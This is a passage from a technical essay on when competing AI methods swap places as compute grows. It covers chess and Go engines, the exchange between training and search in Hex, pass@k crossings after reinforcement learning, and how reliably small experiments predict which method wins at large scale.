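Hippke designed the experiments to measure *hardware overhang*, which exists when computers are already fast enough for some achievement but nobody has a good enough algorithm. The first, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that Stockfish 8, running on a 1994 desktop computer, would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat him in 1997. The 2021 follow-up measured Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly and moved the date to 1997. Commercial programs on ordinary PCs didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better algorithm was worth around ten years of hardware progress. The 2020 paper estimated this advantage as a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

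The contrast is even bigger in the number of positions examined. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, by Schaeffer's figure, or about 36 billion in three minutes. By the ratings in the 2021 experiment, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level by examining roughly 80,000 positions per move. The comparison is loose, because computer and human ratings come from different pools of players and examining a position can take much more work in one program than in another.

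The new program's advantage shrinks on very slow machines, such as PCs from the 1980s, where no algorithm can do much, so better chess software is a scale-dependent improvement. Some of the shrinkage may be avoidable, because Hippke ran Stockfish 8 without adapting it to old processors. But the experiment also did not reproduce the small memories of old machines, which could have made Stockfish weaker.

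Neural programs do worse on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Leela would play at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, but that Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with about half the computation. Some old machines couldn't run Leela's network at all. However, AlphaZero, running on TPUs, beat Stockfish 8 with a tenth of the time. Which design is stronger therefore depends on the type of chip as well as the amount of computation.

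The opposite test, an old program on a new machine, is harder to find in existing records. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke's third post, reports finding none in a large rating list. The list's rating for Fritz 5.32, a 1997 program, came from a 90 MHz Pentium. Ratings like this combine the effects of better software and better hardware, so they can't be used to measure either effect separately.

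### Go

In Go, each new approach replaced the previous one without a comparable reversal. Early programs used hand-written rules and patterns and played like weak amateurs. Alpha-beta search helped little because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good evaluator. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it.

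Monte Carlo search avoided this problem by playing random games to the end, where the rules determine the winner. The average result of thousands of games gives a rough idea of who is ahead, although a single game is nearly worthless as an evaluation. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone showed in 2006 that this could work, and within several years such programs played at a strong amateur level on the full board. Random games worked much less well in chess, where a single precise reply often decides the result. Chess programs that used traditional Monte Carlo search remained far weaker than those that used alpha-beta search.

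AlphaGo replaced most of the remaining hand-written knowledge with networks trained on human games and then on games against itself. It won 494 of 495 games against other leading Go programs and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. It still used fast simulated games to help evaluate positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither simulated games of this kind nor human games. AlphaZero, which used the same general method for chess, shogi and Go, won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for as many steps.

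Monte Carlo search has remained the leading search method in Go, even though its evaluator has changed completely. Chess programs have also changed their evaluators but have kept alpha-beta search, probably because it needs a fast evaluator and a manageable number of moves, both of which are easier to get in chess than in Go.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

AlphaZero can become stronger through more training or through more search when it plays. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, compared the two in Hex, where players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, its board can be any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gives the ratings a fixed upper limit.

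Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had the versions play one another. Each network improved with training and then levelled off. Different networks performed best at different compute budgets, as some overtook others that had levelled off. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute, whatever the board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time.

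The same result occurs in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex players might similarly have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but says the match may be a coincidence.

A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is also a power law. If each player has a strength γ and beats an opponent with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), then 500 Elo per factor of ten means that γ grows as compute to the power 1.25. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar power laws that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago. Two methods with different exponents would cross at most once, until one approached perfect play and the other began to catch up. Perfect play on a 9 by 9 Hex board took less than three hours of training on one graphics card, and each extra row and column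 multiplied the compute required by about seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

Jones then took networks trained for the 9 by 9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example about 34 positions per move instead of 512. This exchange stops at one position per move, when no search is left to remove. For a fixed network, the benefit of search also levelled off. Caballero and colleagues later extrapolated one of these curves accurately with their formula for curves with breaks.

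Because training happens once and search happens on every move, the cheaper choice depends on how much the program will play. Suppose one program uses training compute T and search compute S per move, while an equally strong program uses 10T and S/15. Over M moves their total costs are

T + M·S and 10T + M·S/15

The less trained program uses less total compute at the start. The totals are equal when M·S is about 9.6T, and from then on the heavily trained program always uses less. With Jones's exchange rate, reaching a given strength takes the least total compute when about 54% goes to training and the rest to search. A program that will play millions of games should rely more on training, and less on search, than one built for a single short match.

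## Sampling, search and reinforcement learning in language models

Developers can use compute either to train a language model or to let it work longer on each question, the same kind of trade-off that Jones measured in Hex. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same problem can give different answers. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. It suits tasks where a program can check every attempt, for example by running code against tests, because one right answer is then enough.

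Suppose one model always solves 40% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. The first scores 40% however many attempts it gets. The second scores 1 − 0.95^k after k attempts, which is 5% for one attempt, 37% for nine, 40.1% for ten and 99% for 90, so it takes the lead at the tenth attempt.

If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, its pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all problems. For k = 1, this is the model's average accuracy. When k is large, the model has almost certainly solved every problem it usually gets right, so the score depends on the problems it rarely solves.

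Two pass@k curves can cross more than once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a limit on the number of crossings. The limit depends on the share of problems that each model solves with a success rate of p or less. As p rises from 0 to 1, the model with the larger share can change, and the curves cross at most as many times as it does. For example, suppose model A solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, while model B solves 90% of the problems 10% of the time and the rest never. A leads up to k = 7, B leads from 8 to about 1,600, and A leads after that. Liu constructed cases with up to six crossings.

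### Base models against reinforcement-trained ones

After pretraining a model on text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, the model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average of those attempts more likely and the others less likely.

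Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they could not solve before. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to the AIME competition. They also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models started up to 30 points ahead on AIME problems and still fell behind.

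Yue and colleagues also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model during training. The table shows its scores on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, while the decline at 256 attempts was faster later. Stopping earlier would have kept most of the gain with only a small decline at 256 attempts.

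The crossing was less consistent than the main result suggests. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, three were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on these problems, and all six were still slightly ahead on MATH500, an easier set.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find. On 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. But a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would produce a right answer given an astronomical number of attempts, so the comparison matters only at numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

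### Lucky answers, longer training and token limits

Wen and colleagues objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that a base model might gain at large k by guessing. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Luck probably explains some crossings in mathematics, where answers are often small whole numbers, but is unlikely to explain them all. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They also found crossings in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

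Another reply is that the models had not been trained for long enough. *ProRL* reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for about 2,000 steps with several measures to keep training stable, found solutions that its base model could not. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested that model and eight other public ones.

Yang found that whether the curves cross can depend on the limit on answer length. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit, and base models tend to produce rambling answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 31% of attempts and its trained counterpart, DeepScaleR, in 12%. Their curves did not cross within 64 attempts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed.

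Many published crossings are also too small to distinguish from chance. Yang tested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one of these crossings was statistically significant, and none was after correcting for the number of tests. This is weak evidence against the crossings, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

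A cleaner test used 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and the longer token limit. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where the base model takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 attempts |
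| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | no crossing |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | no statistically clear crossing |

ProRL's long training did not prevent a crossing on these problems. The two larger models showed no clear crossing, but they differ from the smaller models in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

Yang tested whether such a crossing lasts by training four versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and giving them up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and none caught up. But the final gaps were only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and each gap's error range included zero. A fifth version, trained on written solutions instead, was still 24 problems ahead of the base model.

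### Why trained models lose some problems

A small group of problems accounts for these crossings. In the test with 1,060 problems, the base model solved 33 that DeepScaleR never solved in 128 attempts, and ProRL also failed on 33. Without them, each trained model would have led by about one point at k = 128. Removing equally hard problems that the trained model could still solve did not have this effect. On the problems they lost, the trained models mostly repeated a single wrong answer. The effect of training can be uneven. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them in 105 of its attempts and never solved the other.

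GRPO does little to preserve a model's ability to solve problems it rarely gets right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the problem contributes nothing to the update, while other problems continue to change the model.

Liu models the same effect by assuming that a language model chooses among strategies that it uses for many problems. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ grows with training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Strategies with below-average success become rarer. If one of them is the only way to solve certain problems, the model gets worse at those problems even as its average accuracy rises.

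Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this follows partly from Liu's assumption that the set of strategies and their success rates never change. Real training might add strategies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that 12.7% of a trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of 16 answers from the base model to the same question. This suggests that training may add strategies, but an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

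In some experiments, training also raised scores at large k. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The same training lowered pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME problems. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

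The curves can also cross the other way, with the trained model overtaking the base model as the number of attempts grows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models that use tools. On one group of tasks, the base model led 36.3% to 33.5% at one attempt, but the trained model took the lead at about four attempts and was 4 percentage points ahead at 64.

The choice of training problems may explain part of this variety. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), ordinary training enables a model to solve some new problems, but over time it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The crossing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common in mathematics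 with standard training, but reinforcement learning doesn't always cause it. All of these tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Choosing one answer from many

Often no program can check the attempts, so the system has to choose one itself. Pass@k is then an upper limit on its accuracy, and its actual accuracy curve depends on how it chooses.

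A *majority vote* returns the most common answer. It needs no judge, but with more attempts it settles on the model's most frequent answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three attempts and about 2% of the time with 101. Averaged over many questions, accuracy usually rises at first as attempts are added and then levels off.

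*Best-of-n* generates n answers and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. *LATTS* (2025) describes a version that uses the scores as weights in a vote, so several fairly good answers that agree can beat a single answer with the top score. *Guided tree search* applies the scoring model to unfinished solutions. Its most common form, beam search, keeps the few most promising ones, extends each by a step and scores them again. Lookahead search, which is closely related to the tree search in game programs, first works a few steps ahead to make each score more accurate.

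An imperfect scoring model can make accuracy fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right, 79% are wrong and get low scores, and 1% are wrong but get higher scores than any right answer. Best-of-n then succeeds only if it has at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

0.99^n − 0.79^n

The success rate is 20% with one attempt and 81% with ten. It peaks at 83% with 14, then falls to 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. Misleading answers are rare, but a larger sample is more likely to contain one, and one is enough to make the checker choose wrongly. With a perfect checker, more attempts would never lower the success rate.

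Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared beam search with best-of-n sampling on competition mathematics. Beam search did better on small compute budgets, but best-of-n often overtook it on large ones. On easier problems, more beam search lowered accuracy, apparently because the search steered towards solutions that the scoring model overrated. On moderately hard problems, beam search kept its lead. Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute.

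Longer reasoning uses the extra compute on a single answer, which lets the model check and correct its work. It has become much more important since 2024, as developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. But its performance curve can also turn downward. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which longer chains of reasoning often lowered accuracy, and concludes that no strategy is best everywhere. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that learned scoring models are only proxies, whose reliability depends on how they were trained and are used.

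### S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning

The amount of reinforcement learning is itself a resource, and recipes for it can change places as it grows. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to compare recipes, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

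R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the training compute and R₀ the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With a typical B of 1.92, a model that has made half its gain needs only ten times the compute to make 99% of it. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore levels off much sooner than pretraining.

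*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared its own recipe, ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques, with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, 0.61. The paper also tested how well its formula predicted the rest of a run. The formula was fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a larger ScaleRL run, which continued to 100,000, and to the first 16,000 of a run with a bigger mixture-of-experts model, which continued to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curves.

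These tests extended the curves by only two or three times, but the choice of formula still changed the predicted ceiling. A power law fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run implied a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit left out more of the early results. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65. The formula can't predict when training will break down, as it did with the DeepSeek-style recipe, which became unstable after about 6,000 hours, when too many answers were hitting the token limit.

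Two changes to ScaleRL made training slower at first but raised the ceiling.

| Version | C_mid (chip-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 14,000 tokens per answer, batches of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

By these fits, after 5,000 hours the standard version has made 79% of its eventual gain and the version with longer answers only 18%. Anyone comparing them at that point would choose the standard version. The fitted curves cross at about 28,000 hours if both start from a pass rate of 0.4, and at about 40,000 if they start from 0.2. The ceilings differ by 0.035, only a little more than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues allow for random variation between runs, so the location of the crossing is uncertain.

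Two S-shaped curves that start from the same pass rate can cross at most twice, because setting them equal and clearing the fractions leaves a constant and two power-law terms, the same form as for power laws with floors. For the standard and longer-answer versions, the second crossing is at a tiny fraction of a second of compute, too small to be meaningful. On these fits, the longer-answer version therefore stays ahead after it overtakes the standard one.

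A recipe's ceiling depends on how its parts work together. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with ScaleRL. When Khatri and colleagues undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, nearly every version approached a similar ceiling, and the versions differed mainly in how fast they approached it.

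The best way to divide the sampling also changes with the budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends covering more problems in each update if there is time for only a few updates, and making more attempts at each problem as the budget grows. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they kept the total batch size fixed and thought differences might appear with much larger batches.

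Later studies give the S-shaped curve mixed support. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

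Shen and colleagues could not estimate the ceiling reliably from the runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), so they fitted a straight line as well as an S-shaped curve. The choice between them affects which recipe appears likely to win, because only the S-shaped curve allows a recipe that is improving faster now to level off below its rival.

An estimate of the ceiling can be stable and still be wrong. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model learned to prove theorems partly by training on problems it had made up. The fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped some of the data, but they still treated the estimate as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

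Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling-law predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit the laws. In the video game Craftax, the predictions were accurate, but the best achievable performance did not follow a single straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that scaling laws exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

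## How well small experiments pick the winner at large scale

If performance curves seldom crossed, a small trial would be enough to choose which method to scale up. Researchers have tested this by comparing the same methods at several sizes and counting how often the small-scale winner also wins at a larger size. In the largest such test, which compared training data, the winner stayed the same about four times out of five. That rate depends heavily on what researchers measure and how well they tune the small models.

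### Choosing training data with small models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 25 text collections, including well-known web datasets and filtered or mixed versions of them. For each collection, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points per size. They then compared every pair of collections, 300 in all, checking whether the collection that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

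Comparing models at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the large-scale winner in about 80% of pairs. Training these models took about 2% as much compute as training the large ones. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used in the trials.

The 20% rate of wrong picks can overstate or understate how many pairs of curves crossed. Accuracy varied between repeated billion-parameter runs on the same text, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some collections, so chance explains some of the reversals between nearly equal collections. The rate also misses pairs whose curves crossed twice. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the high success rate that there are relatively few crossings, but they also report that the measured trends "cross over frequently" and that true crossings are hard to tell from noise.

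None of the eight curve-fitting methods tested did better than a ranking at one size for the same compute. One likely reason is that each fit has to estimate several quantities from noisy results, and the errors grow when the curve is extended. These errors probably outweigh the advantage that fitting curves to several small sizes should have, which is that it can predict a crossing at larger sizes when a ranking at one size can't.

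Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, needed far larger trials. The best measure also depended on the task and on the size of the small model. At small sizes, it was often the probability that a model gave to the right answer, rather than whether it ranked that answer first. A tiny model fails nearly every programming problem whatever text it learned from, but the probability it gives to a correct program can still show which text was more useful. With this measure, predictions for two programming tests improved from about chance to 80% correct. Closer to the target size, how often the model ranked the right answer first became the better predictor.

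Some choices reverse over a much smaller range of sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a Wikipedia-based dataset 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. A reversal in this direction makes sense because larger models overfit repeated text sooner.

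### Settings that reverse the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers tune a large model's settings to the dataset they have chosen, so the best dataset is the one that does best after tuning. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

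They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the step lowers the loss on test text by about

aη − bη²

where a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. When η is tiny, only a matters. If one dataset has both the larger a and the larger b, it leads only while η is below (a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂). The two datasets can therefore change places even though the model and the amount of data stay the same.

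Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This produces poor models, but their ranking better predicts the large models' ranking. The team tested the idea on 23 data collections with models of up to a billion parameters, tuning each large model to its own data, which took more than 20,000 training runs. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with low ones.

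Many apparent crossings between training datasets may therefore come from unsuitable settings. But using a low learning rate only helps identify which dataset will lead after tuning, and doesn't provide an estimate of the budget at which the lead might change. Wang and colleagues also tested it only in training runs without repeated text, so it may not work for choosing how often to repeat text.

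### How much tuning a small model needs

Better tuning moved the crossing between neural and phrase-based translation by a factor of more than 30. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning a reliable curve requires. They trained transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing the learning rate, batch size and five other settings at random for each run. They then fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions for larger models.

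| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Results too noisy for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak predictions for larger models |
| 256 | Accurate predictions |

Small models were the most sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. With 16 tries, all would still miss it 27% of the time for the smaller model.

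If researchers try the same small number of settings at every model size, their small models will fall further short of their best possible performance than their large ones, and the performance curve will look steeper than it would if every model were well tuned. The effect is stronger for a method that is harder to tune. Such a method can seem to be catching up with its rival when it is only becoming easier to tune as models grow.

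Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to how many settings matter. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. If γ independent settings matter, the share of random choices within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(γ/2). After M tries, the expected gap to the best loss therefore shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes four times as many tries if γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if γ is 1. They estimate that γ falls to about 1 as models grow.

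Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the squared error of the curve's predictions for larger models by 98%. Other choices mattered less, and different ways of counting parameters had little effect on accuracy.

### Where to put normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues then applied their method to a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values to keep them in a steady range. The original design, *post-norm*, normalizes the sum of a block's input and output, while *pre-norm* normalizes the input before the block processes it. Pre-norm is now standard, but as late as 2019 an influential study found post-norm better for translation with plenty of data.

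The researchers trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm they tried 128 settings at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They fitted curves to the results from the two smaller sizes and kept the largest for testing. The whole comparison used less compute than five training runs of a billion-parameter model, because one such run uses as much as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or about 65,000 at 4 million.

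Before comparing the curves, the researchers checked whether the comparison would be reliable. Good settings became much more common as the pre-norm models grew, but only slightly more common for post-norm, where a second cluster of runs remained at a worse loss. Pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss scored similarly on simple tests, so loss was a fair basis for comparison. The fitted curve predicted the loss at the largest size very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

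Pre-norm did better over the tested range. In the fitted curves, it stays ahead at larger budgets if both designs share a floor, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design has its own. Both versions of the fit predicted the largest models about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show which assumption is right.

Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm because it leads where the curves are most reliable and is easier to tune. Those are sensible reasons to choose a design, but they don't rule out a later crossing. The crossing disappeared when the curves were assumed to share a floor, which is unsurprising because different floors are one of the main reasons curves cross. The post-norm curve may also still reflect imperfect tuning. And the researchers already knew which design the field had adopted, so this was an easier test than forecasting the winner between two new designs.

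### Why the floor decides the forecast

The method with the lower estimated floor is always the predicted winner at scales far beyond the data, but small experiments measure the floor less accurately than any other part of the curve.

A small calculation shows how large the resulting uncertainty can be. Suppose someone measures losses of L₁, L₂ and L₃ at three budgets, each ten times the one before. If the curve is a floor plus a power law, the floor is

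E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)²/((L₁ − L₂) − (L₂ − L₃))

The formula divides by the difference between two successive improvements, which is usually small, so a slight error in any of the losses has a large effect on the result. The table shows this for first and second losses of 4.00 and 3.40.

| Third loss | Predicted loss at 10 times the largest budget | At 1,000 times | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.93 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.23 |
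| 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.17 | 1.60 |
| 2.97 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.88 |

A change of 0.04 in one measurement changes the next prediction by 0.10 and the floor by 0.65. Two methods with the same true curve could easily have estimated floors several tenths apart, and one would then wrongly appear clearly better at very large budgets.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training runs. They fitted several curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors varied widely.

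### Newer tools for testing extrapolations

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of extrapolating a method's loss. Its developers trained about 1,000 language models and 1,000 models that match images with text. They used TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, to predict the results of other possible runs. Predicting 100 language-model runs takes 17 seconds, while training them would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. Other researchers can therefore test an extrapolation method many times without a large computer.

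In the benchmark's main test, each method was given only runs below a compute limit and had to predict the best loss at 20 times that limit. No combination of formula and way of choosing runs was best for both image-text and language models. When runs were chosen by CARBS, a search procedure that uses earlier results to concentrate on promising settings, the Chinchilla formula predicted better for image-text models and a Kaplan-style power law for language models. CARBS found good models early, but its runs were too similar to show how the best model size changes with compute, so a search for one good model can be a poor way to measure a performance curve.

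These results are limited evidence about crossings. TabPFN's predictions of language-model loss had a typical error of 0.27, which is larger than the gap between many rival methods, although the error may be smaller for well-tuned runs. In addition, *ScAn-Bench* tests how well people can extend one method's curve, which is easier than predicting which of two close curves will be lower.

*ArchSpace* is more directly useful for choosing between architectures. Its first stage compares a new design with an older one at five compute budgets, using one of three procedures. The one that uses the least compute reuses the older design's settings, another tries four to six model sizes at each budget, and the third also tunes the learning rate and batch size at every size. The second stage checks whether an advantage survives longer training by training billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens,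 over ten times as much text per parameter as in the first stage.

The fitted curves had stayed within 0.5% of the measured loss in shorter runs at larger budgets, but they were off by up to 1.5% in the second stage. The best learning rate in that stage was about 3.6 times the predicted one.

An error of 0.5% matters because rival designs often differ by only about 1%. The curves predicted a loss slightly too high for the Qwen3.5 design and slightly too low for OLMo3. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the right winner but only about half of its measured lead of 0.028. If the two designs had been closer, errors of this size could have made the curves predict the wrong winner.

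In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked proposed changes to Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, using small trials that took 79% to 88% less compute than full training. For one model, six of the 14 test changes had effects larger than the normal variation between repeated runs, and the trials put these six in the right order. Random guessing would do that once in 720 attempts. Over all 14 changes, the rank correlation between the trials and full training was between 0.76 and 0.80. However, an engineer can't tell in advance which part of the ranking to trust, because only full training shows which effects are larger than the noise.

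Wesanekar and colleagues' tests on public data show that the way people shrink a model matters as much as how far they shrink it. A recommendation model stores a table for each type of information, such as the page or the advertiser, with a list of numbers in every row. For a public model called DeepFM, trials with half as many rows ranked ten test changes in nearly the same order as full-scale tests, with a correlation of 0.94. Trials with lists half as long had a correlation of only 0.12. Combining the two reductions gave −0.49, which means that changes that did better in the trials tended to do worse at full scale. The researchers recommend testing each way of shrinking a model on past changes whose full-scale effects are already known, and rejecting any method that reverses the direction of more than 15% to 20% of those effects.

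### A procedure for comparing two methods

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that someone has to run larger experiments to establish whether the results of small ones hold at larger scales. Together with the evidence on tuning and floors, this suggests the following procedure for testing whether one method will overtake another.

1. Tune both methods separately at every scale, and try more settings for the one that is harder to tune. The smallest models need the most thorough search and are the cheapest to search. If doubling the number of settings still lowers the best loss noticeably, it is too early to fit a curve. Every run should finish its full schedule, because the order can reverse as the learning rate falls.

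2. Test at three or more widely spaced budgets. The three sizes in the normalization study covered a thousandfold range of compute. Increase data and model size together, in roughly the proportions planned for the final system. The forecast that mixtures of experts would lose their advantage came from experiments that kept the amount of data fixed.

3. Hold out the largest scale when fitting the curves, then use it to test them. Check the predicted gap between the methods as well as the predicted loss of each, since two small errors in opposite directions can halve a lead or reverse it.

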